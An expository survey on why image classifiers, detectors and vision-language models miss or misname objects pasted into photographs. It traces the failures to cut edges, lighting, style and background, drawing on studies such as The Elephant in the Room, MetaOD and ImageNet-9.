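# Why image recognisers miss objects pasted into photographs: edges, lighting, style and background

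## How pictures are composited and how recognition is tested

A composite is a picture made by pasting an object cut from one image into another. Advertisers use composites to put furniture into rooms, film studios to put actors in places they never visited, and researchers to produce training images cheaply. A composite is unharmonised if the editor does nothing to make the object fit its new scene. Image recognition systems, which name or locate the objects in a picture, often miss or misname the pasted object in an unharmonised composite.

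### From pixels to labels

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers (for red, green and blue) that usually run from 0 to 255. A classifier takes this grid, computes a score for every label on a fixed list, and gives the whole image the label with the highest score. It learns how to score labels during training, when the program processes many labelled pictures and repeatedly adjusts millions of internal numbers, called weights, so that the correct labels score higher. Anything in the pictures that helps predict the label can affect the weights, even if it isn't part of the object.

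One of the two main designs for image recognisers, the convolutional network, slides small grids of weights called filters, often three pixels by three, across the picture. At each position it multiplies the pixels by the weights and adds up the results. A very simple filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. On a row of grey levels 60, 60, 200, 200 it gives 0, 140, 0, so it responds only at the step. Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones, combining responses to edges into responses to textures, then to parts such as an ear or a wheel, then to whole objects. Each layer also covers a wider area of the picture than the one before, so a later layer's response to an object usually mixes in some of its surroundings.

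A transformer, a design first used for language processing, cuts the picture into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. It then updates each list with information from the others, weighted by computed relevance, in an operation called self-attention. In the standard version, distant parts of a picture can influence each other from the first layer on. Some networks combine convolutions with transformer layers. *MV-CoLight* (2025), a system for fitting pasted objects into scenes, first applies 3×3 convolutions, then transformer layers with attention limited to local windows.

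Unlike a classifier, a detector finds several objects in an image and gives each a box, a label and a confidence score. A typical detector scores many candidate boxes and discards those that largely duplicate a more confident one. In *Cut, Paste and Learn*, Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017) argue that detectors depend more on the local features of a region than on the layout of the scene. If they are right, the look of a cup and its join with the background matter much more to a cup detector than whether the cup stands on a table or on the floor. They trained detectors on composites and tested them on real photographs, so their results are only indirect evidence of how detectors perform when tested on composites.

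A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. According to *LRCP* (2026), which presents a way to run such models more efficiently, most current large ones have the same three parts. A vision transformer extracts features from the image, a projector converts them into tokens like those the language model uses for words, and the language model processes them together with the question. It produces the answer one token at a time, based on the image, the question and the answer so far, rather than choosing from a fixed list of labels. The language model has also learned from text which things tend to go together, so both these associations and the pixels can influence the answer.

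### Making a composite

The editor starts with a mask, the map that says which pixels belong to the object. A person can trace it, a segmentation network can predict it, and for an object that exists only as a 3D model the rendering software supplies it exactly. The editor cuts the object out along the mask, resizes the cut-out and the mask together, and chooses a position in the new scene. The last step combines the two images, pixel by pixel and colour by colour:

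I = αF + (1 − α)B

Here F is the value of the foreground object, B is the value of the new background, and α (alpha) is the opacity the mask assigns to that pixel, from 0 to 1. *Fast Multi-Level Foreground Estimation* (Germer, Uelwer and colleagues, 2020) calls this the compositing equation.

If a pixel at the edge has the value 200 in the object and 60 in the background, α = 1 gives the object's 200, α = 0 gives the background's 60, and α = 0.5 gives 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 60 = 130. A binary mask allows only α = 0 or α = 1, so a row of pixels crossing the edge jumps from 60 to 200, and the subtracting filter described earlier gives 140 at a single point. With one half-opaque pixel in between, the row reads 60, 130, 200, and the filter gives 70 at two points, a weaker and wider response. Fractional values of α capture strands of hair and motion blur, which a binary mask has to cut off or include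 whole (Lim, Oh and colleagues, 2026, *VideoMaMa*).

The equation requires F to be the pure colour of the object, but at the object's edge in a real photograph the recorded colour seldom is, because the camera has already mixed the object with its old background. If the old background had the value 20, the half-covered pixel in the source photograph has the value 110. An editor who uses 110 as F gets 0.5 × 110 + 0.5 × 60 = 85 in the composite instead of the correct 130, which gives the object a dark fringe. Germer and colleagues show examples of this fault, in which the old background is visible wherever the object is partly transparent.

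### What a plain paste leaves unadjusted

The edge is only one of the mismatches between the two photographs. *Making Images Real Again* (Niu, Cong and colleagues, 2021), a survey of compositing methods, sorts them into mismatches of appearance, geometry and meaning. A mismatch of meaning is an object in a place where it makes no sense, such as a zebra in a living room. These mismatches are less concrete than the other two kinds, and Niu and colleagues acknowledge that they are open to argument, since a car in the water may be sinking after an accident.

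| Left unadjusted | What the composite then shows | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Edge | A jagged outline, or a fringe of the old background | Blending |
| Colour and brightness | A daytime object in a night scene | Harmonisation |
| Lighting direction | Highlights on the side away from the scene's lamp | Relighting |
| Shadows and reflections | An object that casts no shadow on the floor | Shadow and reflection generation |
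| Sharpness | A crisp object in a blurred scene, or the reverse | Deblurring, super-resolution |
| Noise | A smooth object in a grainy scene | Denoising |
| Scale and position | An oversized dog, a suitcase in mid-air | Automatic placement |
| Perspective | A car and a bus seen from incompatible angles | Warping, or redrawing from a new viewpoint |

Blending means softening or recomputing the pixels near the cut edge so that the join is less visible. The simplest kind blurs the mask with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) weighting, so that α falls from 1 to 0 over several pixels, and leaves the rest of the object unchanged. Poisson blending, which Pérez, Gangnet and Blake introduced in *Poisson Image Editing* (2003), keeps the differences between neighbouring pixels of the object and forces the values along the border to equal those of the new scene. The result is the original object plus a smooth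 correction that spreads inwards from the border, so this method can recolour the whole object, not only its edge. If the object's border pixels are all 200 and the scene's are all 60, the correction is −140 everywhere, and a pixel of 220 in the middle of the object becomes 80.

Harmonisation adjusts the pasted object's colour, brightness or lighting to match the scene. Learned harmonisation uses a network trained on pairs of mismatched and matching pictures. The network in *Lightweight Optimal-Transport Harmonization on Edge Devices* (Larchenko, Guskov and colleagues, 2025) predicts twelve numbers that define a single colour change for the entire object. Because this change depends only on a pixel's colour, it cannot move a highlight from the left side of an object to the right. It also leaves everything outside the mask unchanged. *A Bridge from Paste to Place* (Li, Zhu and colleagues,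 2026) stresses that an object that really stood in the scene would receive the scene's light and also change the light on the surfaces around it. In one of the paper's comparisons, an existing tool relights the object but does not add a cast shadow.

### Test pictures and scores

Researchers test recognition on standard collections of labelled photographs, usually ImageNet for classifiers and COCO (Common Objects in Context) for detectors. The best-known version of ImageNet has 1,000 labels and more than a million training images, most of them web photographs with one main subject. COCO shows everyday scenes with several objects in each. It supplies a box and an outline for every instance of 80 categories, which also makes it easy to cut out objects for composites. Niu and colleagues describe a set of 73,470 composites that researchers made from COCO objects and backgrounds, then labelled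 by hand according to whether the object's placement was plausible.

The standard measure for a classifier is accuracy, the share of test images whose top-scoring label is correct. Accuracy can be a little unfair on composites. If a classifier labels a picture of an elephant on a sofa "sofa", it has named something in the picture, but the label counts as an error if the answer key lists "elephant".

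A detector's predicted box counts as correct only if it has the right label and its overlap with the true box meets a set threshold. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset sideways by 20 pixels, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so their overlap is 0.67. That meets a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 0.75.

The scorer then ranks all the boxes for one category by confidence and goes down the list, noting at each correct box what share of the boxes so far were correct. In its simplest version, average precision is the average of those shares over all the real objects. Suppose a test set contains two elephants and the detector's three boxes, in ranked order, are right, wrong and right. The shares are 1/1 and 2/3, so the average precision is 0.83. If the detector had missed the second elephant, that elephant's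 share would be 0 and the average precision would drop to 0.5. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the mean of the average precision over all categories.

Papers report mAP at different overlap thresholds. Dwibedi and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5. *Semantically-Guided Domain Randomization for Industrial Object Detection in Low-Image-Budget Regimes* (Araya-Martinez, Mohan and Lambrecht, 2026) follows the COCO convention, which averages over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The COCO convention also penalises loose boxes and gives lower numbers for the same detector, so the two kinds of figure are not directly comparable.

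All these scores measure performance on a particular set of pictures, and a model that does well on one set can do badly on another. A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is tested on. Lim and colleagues give an example from video matting, the task of extracting moving objects, including their soft edges, from footage. Most matting models are trained on composites with unrealistic lighting and motion blur, which is one reason they generalise poorly to real video. A classifier trained on photographs faces the reverse shift when it has to label an unharmonised composite.

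A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what defines the object. Dwibedi and colleagues found one when they trained detectors on objects pasted without blending. Every object in the training images had a cut edge, and the detectors learned to use these edges, often at the expense of the object's appearance. They then did worse on photographs of real kitchens, where objects have no cut edges.

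Shortcuts of this kind do no visible harm until a distribution shift removes the cue. Larchenko and colleagues describe how this can happen to harmonisation networks. The masks in a widely used training collection extend slightly past the object and include slivers of background. The collection's makers changed the colours of everything inside the mask, including these slivers, and left the rest of the scene unchanged. A network can therefore work out the right colour correction by comparing the recoloured slivers with the unchanged background next to them, with little regard to the object. An exact mask from a 3D renderer contains no slivers, so the network's performance can fall sharply when it is given one.

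### Four candidate causes

A recognition system may fail on a composite because of the background, the edge, the lighting or the style. Style here means the overall look that a camera, its processing or an artist gives a picture, including its sharpness and grain. A photographed dog pasted into an oil painting is an extreme mismatch in style.

Pasting an object into another photograph usually changes its edges, lighting, style and background together. In a well-known kind of test picture, an elephant is cut from a safari photograph and pasted into a living room. A sofa replaces the grass and the other elephants, and an outline runs around the animal where the mask ended. Midday sun lights the elephant's back while a lamp lights the room, and no shadow falls on the carpet. The two photographs also came from different cameras, so they differ in sharpness and noise. The experimenter introduces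 all these changes just by moving the pixels, because photographs taken in different places with different equipment already differ in these ways. Comparing a model's score on the original photograph with its score on the composite therefore measures the combined effect of all four changes.

Testing one possible cause of a missed object requires composites in which only that cause varies. To vary only the lighting, Li and colleagues use rendered scenes. They keep the camera, the object's pose and the background fixed, render the object under different illumination, and paste it into the empty scene exactly where it belongs. Niu and colleagues describe an easier method, which is to recolour one object in an ordinary photograph. Repairing a finished composite separates the causes less cleanly. Poisson blending removes the abrupt colour change at the object's edge by shifting the colour of the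 whole object, so if a model's score rises afterwards, either change could be the reason.

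## What goes wrong when an object is pasted into a scene

A detector can fail on a composite in three ways. It can miss the pasted object, which means that none of its boxes fits the object. It can misname the object, which means that a box fits but has the wrong label. The paste can also have side effects, in which other objects that the detector found in the original photograph are no longer detected or get a different label or box.

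A single score can hide which of these happened. A detector that misses a pasted elephant loses one correct box, and one that labels the elephant "chair" also adds a false box. A score for the elephant alone stays the same when the detector stops detecting the cup on the table.

Other kinds of model need slightly different definitions of a miss. When a classifier outputs "sofa" for an elephant on a sofa, the label alone doesn't show whether the elephant affected it. A vision-language model can generate a statement that there is no elephant, or a description that leaves it out.

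### The elephant in the living room

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) demonstrated all three failures in detectors. They cut an elephant from one COCO photograph and pasted it at different positions across a living-room photograph, also from COCO, without adjusting its appearance to match the room. The detector, a version of the widely used Faster R-CNN, had been trained on COCO images that included elephants.

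The detector produced no box for the elephant at several positions, and at one it labelled the elephant "chair". Its confidence also changed sharply with the elephant's position. The elephant affected the detection of other objects too. The detector stopped finding a cup and a book at some positions, and it relabelled a chair as a couch.

An elephant in a living room is a contrived case, so Rosenfeld and colleagues also drew pairs of COCO photographs at random. They pasted a random object from one photograph into the other and moved it in steps of 10 pixels, which gave about a thousand composites for a typical pair. They excluded objects that were too large to move much or too small to recognise without their context. They then ran five detectors, whose mAP scores on COCO were between 21 and 43, on the composites.

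In one of these pairs, a keyboard is pasted among hot dogs. The strongest detector correctly identified the keyboard with high confidence, but it now labelled a partly covered hot dog as a sandwich and a doughnut, and the visible part of a small sign as a book. With the keyboard in another position, it labelled the second hot dog as a teddy bear. Rosenfeld and colleagues ranked the composites by how many new categories appeared in the output and chose their examples from the top, so the published pictures are among the worst.

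Rosenfeld and colleagues also copied objects to another place in the same photograph, to check whether detectors fail simply because two categories never appear together in their training images. The errors continued in the four photographs they show. The foot of a copied cow was labelled a "remote" when it was near a television, and the bottom of a plant was labelled a handbag or a cup when it was partly hidden and near a person's hand. The copy comes from the same camera as its scene and has much the same style, so camera and style mismatches are unlikely causes here, but the cut edge and the unusual position are still possible ones. With only four photographs and no error counts, we can't tell how much of the problem went away.

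In the most informative demonstration, another detector, YOLOv3, labelled a partly visible cat "zebra". Rosenfeld and colleagues first blacked out everything outside the detector's box, and the label stayed the same. They then blacked out the pixels inside the box that didn't belong to the cat, and the label changed to "cat". When they filled the area outside the box with random noise, the label changed again, to "dog". So pixels that weren't part of the cat affected its label, both inside and outside the box, at least in this picture.

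Pasted objects also had distant effects in a different kind of system. Rosenfeld and colleagues uploaded a couple of composites to Google's online image service, which can transcribe text. When they moved a pasted keyboard from one place to another, both far from a sign, the service's transcription of the sign changed from "dog bi" to "La Cop".

### How often a paste changes other detections

For an estimate of frequency, Rosenfeld and colleagues used 29 photographs and moved a pasted object across each in steps of 5 pixels. They paired the boxes in each composite with boxes of the same label in the original photograph, choosing the pairs that gave the largest total overlap, and computed a score:

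S = (sum of the overlaps of all pairs) / max(n′ − 1, n)

Here n is the number of boxes in the original photograph and n′ is the number in the composite. Subtracting 1 accounts for the pasted object's own box. Suppose the original has four boxes, and after the paste the detector finds the elephant but loses the cup, while the other three boxes stay where they were. Then n′ is 4 and S is 3/4, or 0.75. If the detector also misses the elephant, n′ is 3 and S is still 0.75.

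| Percentage of positions affected, by threshold | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All positions | 10.3 | 20.6 | 31.3 | 53.7 | 75.6 |
| All positions, labels ignored | 6.6 | 15.9 | 25.7 | 52.6 | 75.5 |
| Paste covers at most 20% of any original object | 3.1 | 6.7 | 8.2 | 22.6 | 51.3 |
| Paste covers no original object | 2.4 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 9.0 | 22.4 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the paste changed the detection of at least one original object at 20.6% of positions. Many of these changes are unsurprising, because the figure includes positions where the pasted object hid most or all of another object. The figure drops to 4.5% when the paste covers none of the original objects, which is the better estimate of how often a paste affects objects elsewhere in the picture. Ignoring labels lowers the 20.6% only to 15.9%, so most of the side effects involved boxes that vanished,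 appeared or moved, rather than just changing label.

The figures on the right of the table mean little, though they look alarming. Moving a 100 by 100 pixel box sideways by one pixel reduces its overlap with its original position to 0.98, which fails a threshold of 0.99.

It is unclear what the threshold applies to. According to the table's caption, it is the smallest overlap at which two boxes count as a match, but according to the main text, it is the smallest acceptable S for the whole picture. The picture with the lost cup counts as affected under the caption's rule but not under the main text's, since its S of 0.75 is above 0.5. If the main text is correct, the share of positions with at least one changed detection was probably higher than 20.6%.

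Neither rule counts misses of the pasted object, so 20.6% is not the rate at which detectors miss pasted objects. Rosenfeld and colleagues show such misses, and the misnamed elephant, only as examples.

### Why a detector is vulnerable

Rosenfeld and colleagues suspect that most of these errors have one cause, which they call feature interference. Faster R-CNN first computes a grid of features for the whole picture. For each rectangle that may contain an object, it then keeps the largest value in each part of the rectangle and uses these values to choose a label. Animals aren't rectangular, so an elephant's rectangle also contains the carpet between its legs. A feature's receptive field, the area of the picture that influences it, can also extend well beyond the rectangle. The features used to label the elephant are therefore affected by the sofa, and vice versa. The experiment with the cat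 supports this explanation directly, though only for one picture.

Non-maximum suppression, the step in which a detector discards near-duplicate boxes, could spread a pasted object's effect to distant parts of the picture. Suppose boxes A and B overlap heavily and have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, so the detector discards B. If a pasted object covers part of the object in A and lowers A's confidence to 0.5, the detector keeps B and discards A instead. It may then also discard a third box that overlaps B but not A, and such changes could continue across the picture. Rosenfeld and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation of the distant changes but report no test of it.

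Imperfect shift invariance may explain why the recogniser detects the elephant in some positions and misses it in others. Many networks shrink their feature grids by keeping only some of the values. If a row of filter responses is 0, 140, 0, 0, where 140 marks an edge, a layer that keeps the first and third values outputs 0, 0 and loses the edge. If the object moves one pixel to the right, the row becomes 0, 0, 140, 0 and the layer outputs 0, 140. Real networks lose less, because neighbouring filters partly make up for one another, but a small movement can still change the final output. This problem affects objects that were really in the scene just as much as pasted ones.

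Occlusion, in which one object hides part of another, removes evidence the detector needs, but the detectors often coped with it well, even in these composites. Rosenfeld and colleagues also mention learned associations between objects, and the possibility that abrupt cut edges are unlike anything in the training photographs.

A whole-image classifier has no boxes, so it does not use rectangular pooling regions or non-maximum suppression. It still has wide receptive fields and imperfect shift invariance, and occlusion can hurt it too. The background can influence it even more easily than it influences a detector, because a classifier usually combines features from the entire picture before choosing a label.

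Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Deep Learning Models for Image Analysis Using Object-Relevant Metamorphic Relations*, tested whether ten classifiers and ten detectors relied on features outside the object. They moved objects to new backgrounds, either blurring or blending the edges, and in other pictures they erased the object and checked whether the prediction changed. By their combined score, more than 5.3% of the classifiers' correct predictions (those with the right label among the top five) relied on such features. The figure for detectors was over 8.5%. The two kinds of model were scored differently, so this is only weak evidence that classifiers are less vulnerable.

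### Testing detectors by inserting objects

Software engineers soon turned object insertion into an automatic test. In *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, Wang and Su (2019) used metamorphic testing, which checks whether a program's outputs for related inputs are related as they should be. For instance, a tester can check that a program gives sin(π + x) = −sin(x) without knowing the correct value of either. Wang and Su checked that inserting an object didn't change the detector's other detections, as it shouldn't if the object covers nothing else.

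Their system, MetaOD, placed objects much more carefully than Rosenfeld and colleagues did:

1. A segmentation network cut 5,843 objects out of 1,000 COCO photographs, and the system discarded the smallest 90% in each category.
2. For each of 500 background photographs, the system chose an object of a category already in the picture, with pixels as similar as possible to the existing examples. A photograph of birds received another bird.
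3. It resized the object to the average size of those examples but didn't rotate or blur it.
4. It pasted the object close to an existing one without letting them overlap, ten times for every object the detector had found.
5. When a paste caused an error, the system tried to move the object towards the centre of the group while keeping the error, which produced further test pictures.

The fourth step came from a pilot experiment in which Wang and Su inserted a bird into 50 photographs. Placing the bird at random caused errors in 1,454 of 14,850 composites (9.8%), while placing it near an existing object caused errors in 2,529 (17.0%). This fits with feature interference, since nearby objects share more of their receptive fields.

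In the main experiment Wang and Su tested four commercial services and four freely available models.

| Detector | Composites | With errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition | 38,939 | 6,060 | 15.6% |
| Google AutoML Vision | 18,655 | 2,738 | 14.7% |
| Microsoft Azure Vision | 20,453 | 2,494 | 12.2% |
| IBM Vision | 13,280 | 1,515 | 11.4% |
| SSD MobileNet | 24,796 | 3,460 | 14.0% |
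| SSD Inception | 29,072 | 3,988 | 13.7% |
| Faster R-CNN ResNet | 70,754 | 7,442 | 10.5% |
| Faster R-CNN Inception ResNet | 76,257 | 10,648 | 14.0% |
| All | 292,206 | 38,345 | 13.1% |

The 13.1% rate covers only side effects. Wang and Su left detection of the inserted object itself out of the comparison, partly because they knew unnatural blending can affect it. When they looked through about 800 of the error pictures, every failure was either an existing object the detector no longer found or a box around nothing. They found no wrong labels or badly drawn boxes.

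The 13.1% rate of side effects doesn't apply to ordinary composites, because the system searched for positions that cause errors. It also treated the detector's output on the original photograph as correct, so it counted the removal of a false box as an error. However, the inserted objects suited their scenes and hid nothing, so neither occlusion nor a strange combination of categories can explain these errors.

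Two later tools of this kind, *MultiTest* (2024) and the connected-vehicle tool described in *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025), also require the system to detect the inserted object correctly. Both relax the requirement that all other detections stay identical, because bounding boxes shift slightly even when nothing is wrong.

Careful insertion can avoid most of these problems. *MObI* (2025) describes a generative model that redraws an object to fit a driving scene, in both the camera image and the laser scan. In a test of 372 objects, an existing detector that uses both sensors found the redrawn objects accurately, though with slightly lower confidence, and its boxes for the other objects hardly moved. The laser data may have helped, so the result doesn't show that a detector using only the image would do as well.

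### Detectors of 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the sliding test on detectors from 2025 or 2026, so the 20.6% and 4.5% describe only detectors from 2018. The strongest of those scored 43 mAP on COCO, whereas *Don't let the information slip away* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 53.4 and 55.2 for two recent detectors. But better scores on ordinary photographs don't guarantee fewer side effects. In Wang and Su's experiment, the most accurate of the four free models (37 mAP) and the least accurate (21 mAP) both failed on 14.0% of composites.

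The closest recent study, *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026), tested five detectors on altered COCO photographs. In one experiment, the researchers moved a single object within its own photograph and used a network to fill the hole it left. On average, the detectors kept 94% of their original average precision on the moved objects, so changing the position did little harm. Rotating the object reduced this figure to 57%, and the detectors produced 30% fewer boxes, which suggests that they mostly missed objects instead of mislabelling them.

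Zlotnikov and colleagues also cut single objects out of photographs and blended them into new scenes. Misses rose by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector, while false boxes became rarer. The detectors may still have misnamed some pasted objects, because the researchers had chosen scenes without other detectable objects, which left little else to mislabel and could explain the drop in false boxes.

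A detector produces candidate boxes before it applies a confidence cut-off. In the 20% of composites where object and scene were least compatible, the share of objects with any well-fitting candidate fell by 22.5%. Where a candidate existed both before and after the change, its confidence fell by only 3.3%. A lower cut-off would therefore recover only some of the missed objects. Zlotnikov and colleagues included detectors based on DETR, a transformer design that doesn't need non-maximum suppression, and these also missed more objects. Non-maximum suppression therefore can't be the general cause of misses, although it may contribute to side effects in older designs.

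Position can matter more than it did in that study. Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, used an image generator to paint unusual objects into street photographs, then tested detectors that search for whatever a text prompt describes. With the prompt "object", the detector Grounding DINO missed 582 of 3,539 generated objects (16%), compared with 25 of 179 real ones (14%). The misses clustered in certain scenes, whatever the generator had painted there, and Mütze and colleagues conclude that location matters more than the kind of object. But each generated object also took its size from the real object it replaced, so some of the effect of location may be due to size.

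Unusual neighbouring objects alone seem to reduce the accuracy of the same detector, Grounding DINO, very little. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) generated whole scenes, so nothing was pasted, and compared usual combinations of objects with combinations that never occur in COCO's training images. Grounding DINO's average precision was 93.3 on the usual combinations and 92.4 on the others. An older type of detector dropped from 88.2 to 83.3. On real photographs, the gap between typical and atypical neighbours was larger, between 5 and 11 points across the five families of models they tested.

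### Vision-language models

Wu, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *AutoHallusion*, come closest to testing vision-language models on unharmonised composites. They pasted objects into scenes without blending, then asked several questions about each picture, sometimes adding the model's own caption to the prompt. GPT-4V-Turbo gave wrong answers about the object's presence in 62.0% of cases when the object clashed with the scene, 50.5% when it was chosen at random and 27.5% when it suited the scene. Since the pasting was equally crude each time, the cut edge can't explain the difference. For clashing objects, the failure rate fell from 78.5% at 100 pixels across to 43.5% at 400. Each case involved more than one question, so these figures overstate how often the model would miss the object if asked once.

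Wu and colleagues also found a side effect in GPT-4V-Turbo similar to those in the detectors. They pasted in one of two objects that usually appear together, such as a coffee maker without coffee beans, and asked about the missing one. GPT-4V-Turbo gave a wrong or inconsistent answer to questions about whether objects were present in 91.5% of the generated scenes.

The scene also affects whether models misname an object. In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025), several vision-language models named objects that researchers had edited into photographs. A scene that suited the object helped the models name it correctly, while an unsuitable scene hindered them.

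Models from early 2026 still sometimes deny that an out-of-place object is present. For *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated 124 scenes, each with such an object, cropped the pictures around it, and asked a neutral yes-or-no question. GPT-5.2 denied the object in 12.5% of the cropped pictures, Claude Opus 4.6 in 11.3% and Gemini 3 Flash in 7.3%. These rates don't apply to pasted objects, because the generator drew each object as part of its scene.

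A vision-language model may have recognised an object that it doesn't mention. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers laid a translucent disc or a yellow star over medical scans and gave four models one of two instructions. When told to count the pairs of ribs, the models mentioned the disc in 0% to 70% of their answers, depending on the model. When told to describe everything, including anything unexpected, they mentioned it in 67% to 96%.

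## The new background and how it is told apart from the paste

A model relies on the background if changing only the background pixels can change its answer. This can be reasonable, since most toasters are in kitchens and a kitchen is therefore evidence that a blurred metal box is a toaster. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) points out that people use context too. Reliance on the background becomes a problem when the object is plainly visible and the background still determines the label.

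Recognisers' reliance on background confounds every test with pasted objects. A background is congruent if the object usually appears in it, and incongruent if it doesn't. The elephant in the living room has an incongruent background, a cut edge and the wrong light, so a wrong label alone doesn't show which of them caused the error.

### Control images

A control image goes through the same processing as the test image but lacks the change under study. For an elephant pasted into a living room, the obvious control is an elephant pasted into a different safari photograph. Both images have a cut edge and the wrong light, but in the control the background still suits the elephant. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of elephants in their original photographs, 80% of those pasted into other safari photographs and 70% of those pasted into living rooms. The living room background accounts for the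 10-point drop from 80% to 70%, and the other effects of pasting account for the 15-point drop from 95% to 80%.

This subtraction only works if pasting harms recognition equally in both scenes. A grey elephant's outline stands out more against a white wall than against dusty ground, so part of the 10 points could still come from the edge. Averaging over many objects and backgrounds reduces the problem but doesn't remove it if congruent backgrounds tend to match the object's colours.

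Experimenters can also put the object on plain grey or black, which leaves the cut edge but removes the context. They can remove the object from the photograph to test how well the model guesses it from the background alone. Or they can cut the object out and paste it back into its own photograph, which keeps its context and lighting, so any change in the model's answers comes from the editing.

### ImageNet-9

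Xiao and colleagues built a widely used set of such pictures, ImageNet-9. They grouped 370 ImageNet labels into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. The test set has 450 photographs per class, so a random guess would be right 11% of the time. They cut out the objects with GrabCut, an algorithm that estimates which pixels inside a hand-drawn box belong to the object, then removed the worst cut-outs from the test set by hand.

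| Variant | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From a random photograph of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From a random photograph of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From a random photograph of the next class on the list |
| No-FG | Object's shape blacked out | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | Object's box blacked out | Unchanged |
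| Only-BG-T | Box filled with copies of a strip of background | Unchanged |

The three Mixed variants take their backgrounds from Only-BG-T, where repeated strips of the background replace the old object. These strips remain visible wherever the new object doesn't cover them. Xiao and colleagues chose this crude filling over a neural network because a network might learn that flowers often have insects on them and fill the hole with an insect.

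A ResNet-50 (a standard convolutional network) trained on ImageNet correctly classified 96.2% of the originals, 82.3% of the objects on same-class backgrounds and 76.3% of those on random backgrounds. The 20-point drop from the first figure to the last overstates the effect of the background's class. The network lost 14 of those points on backgrounds of the right class, so only the other 6 measure that effect.

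The first 14 points have several causes that ImageNet-9 can't separate. GrabCut leaves rough edges, the light doesn't match, and some masks cut off part of the object or include traces of the old background. The object also loses its own surroundings. The nine classes are so broad that a duck pasted into an owl's forest still counts as having a bird's background, so the 6 points probably understate how much this network relies on context.

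### How training changes the split

The two losses vary a lot between networks in these results from Xiao and colleagues. Accuracies are percentages, and the last two columns are in percentage points.

| Network and training images | Original | Same class | Random class | Lost by pasting | Lost by changing the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3, ImageNet | 91.0 | 69.7 | 56.1 | 21.3 | 13.6 |
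| EfficientNet-B0, ImageNet | 95.6 | 79.7 | 67.8 | 15.9 | 11.9 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 96.2 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 13.9 | 6.0 |
| ResNet-50, large nine-class set | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 6.4 | 14.3 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-9 originals | 86.0 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 12.2 | 20.2 |
| ResNet-50, same-class composites | 75.0 | 74.4 | 51.4 | 0.6 | 23.0 |
| ResNet-50, random-class composites | 73.2 | 71.3 | 71.5 | 1.9 | −0.2 |

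The large nine-class set contains all the ImageNet photographs of the 370 labels, labelled only with the nine broad classes. A ResNet-50 trained on it loses about as much accuracy in total as the one trained on ImageNet, but most of the drop comes from the background's class. Xiao and colleagues looked for the reason but leave the question open. Training with finer labels reduced the drop from changing the background's class by only 2.3 points, and training on more photographs made no noticeable difference.

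The last three rows are the most informative because their training sets are the same size. The network trained on same-class composites loses almost no accuracy when an object is pasted, but loses 23 points when the background's class changes. Training with cut edges therefore made the network robust to them but no less reliant on the background. Training on random backgrounds, which don't predict the label, removed both losses.

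Training on random backgrounds lowers accuracy on the original photographs from 86.0% to 73.2%. The network trained on same-class composites could still use the background, yet it reached only 75.0%. Losing the background therefore accounts for less than 2 points of the drop, and the rest comes from training on pasted objects at all, perhaps because nobody checked the training cut-outs by hand.

In some recent models, changing the background's class lowers accuracy more than pasting the object does. In *LeVLJEPA* (2026), three image encoders trained on captioned pictures lose 6 to 7 points when the object is moved to a background from its own class, and a further 11 to 12 when the background comes from a random class. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) reports that transformers with advanced pre-training, such as DINOv2, lose more from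 a change of background class than standard networks trained only on ImageNet. The paper's own model finds the object first and masks out the rest of the picture, which reduces this loss to 2.4 points.

### Worst-case backgrounds

Some backgrounds mislead a classifier far more than a random one does. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the classifier output the background's class. A few backgrounds had this effect on many objects. One of them, taken from an insect photograph with the insect removed, made a ResNet-50 classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects.

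The 87.5% comes from a search, so it isn't the failure rate for ordinary composites. The ResNet-50 trained on the large nine-class set still got 75.6% of objects right on random backgrounds. The search also didn't control for the effects of pasting, so some objects may have been easy to override because a bad mask had already damaged them.

The same caution applies to Xiao and colleagues' estimate that a network trained on the originals needs the background to classify about 35% of the images. They counted the images that the network got right in the original and wrong on a random background, which includes any that it got wrong because of the paste. The network's accuracy is 32 points lower on random backgrounds than on the originals, and 12 of those points are lost even when the new background comes from an image of the same class.

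### From related to unrelated backgrounds

ImageNet-9 only distinguishes between backgrounds of the right class and random ones. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) measured the range in between. The researchers removed the main objects from ImageNet photographs, filled the holes with a network that generates plausible scenery, and pasted in objects from 918 labels. This gave them 953,862 composites on 260 backgrounds. For each background, they ranked the labels by how similarly ten classifiers treat them and the removed object's label. For a photograph that had shown a hen, other birds ranked first.

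All 35 models tested did worse as the distance grew. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points, depending on the model, between the nearest 25 labels and the farthest 25. Every picture in this comparison contains a pasted object, so pasting alone can't explain the fall.

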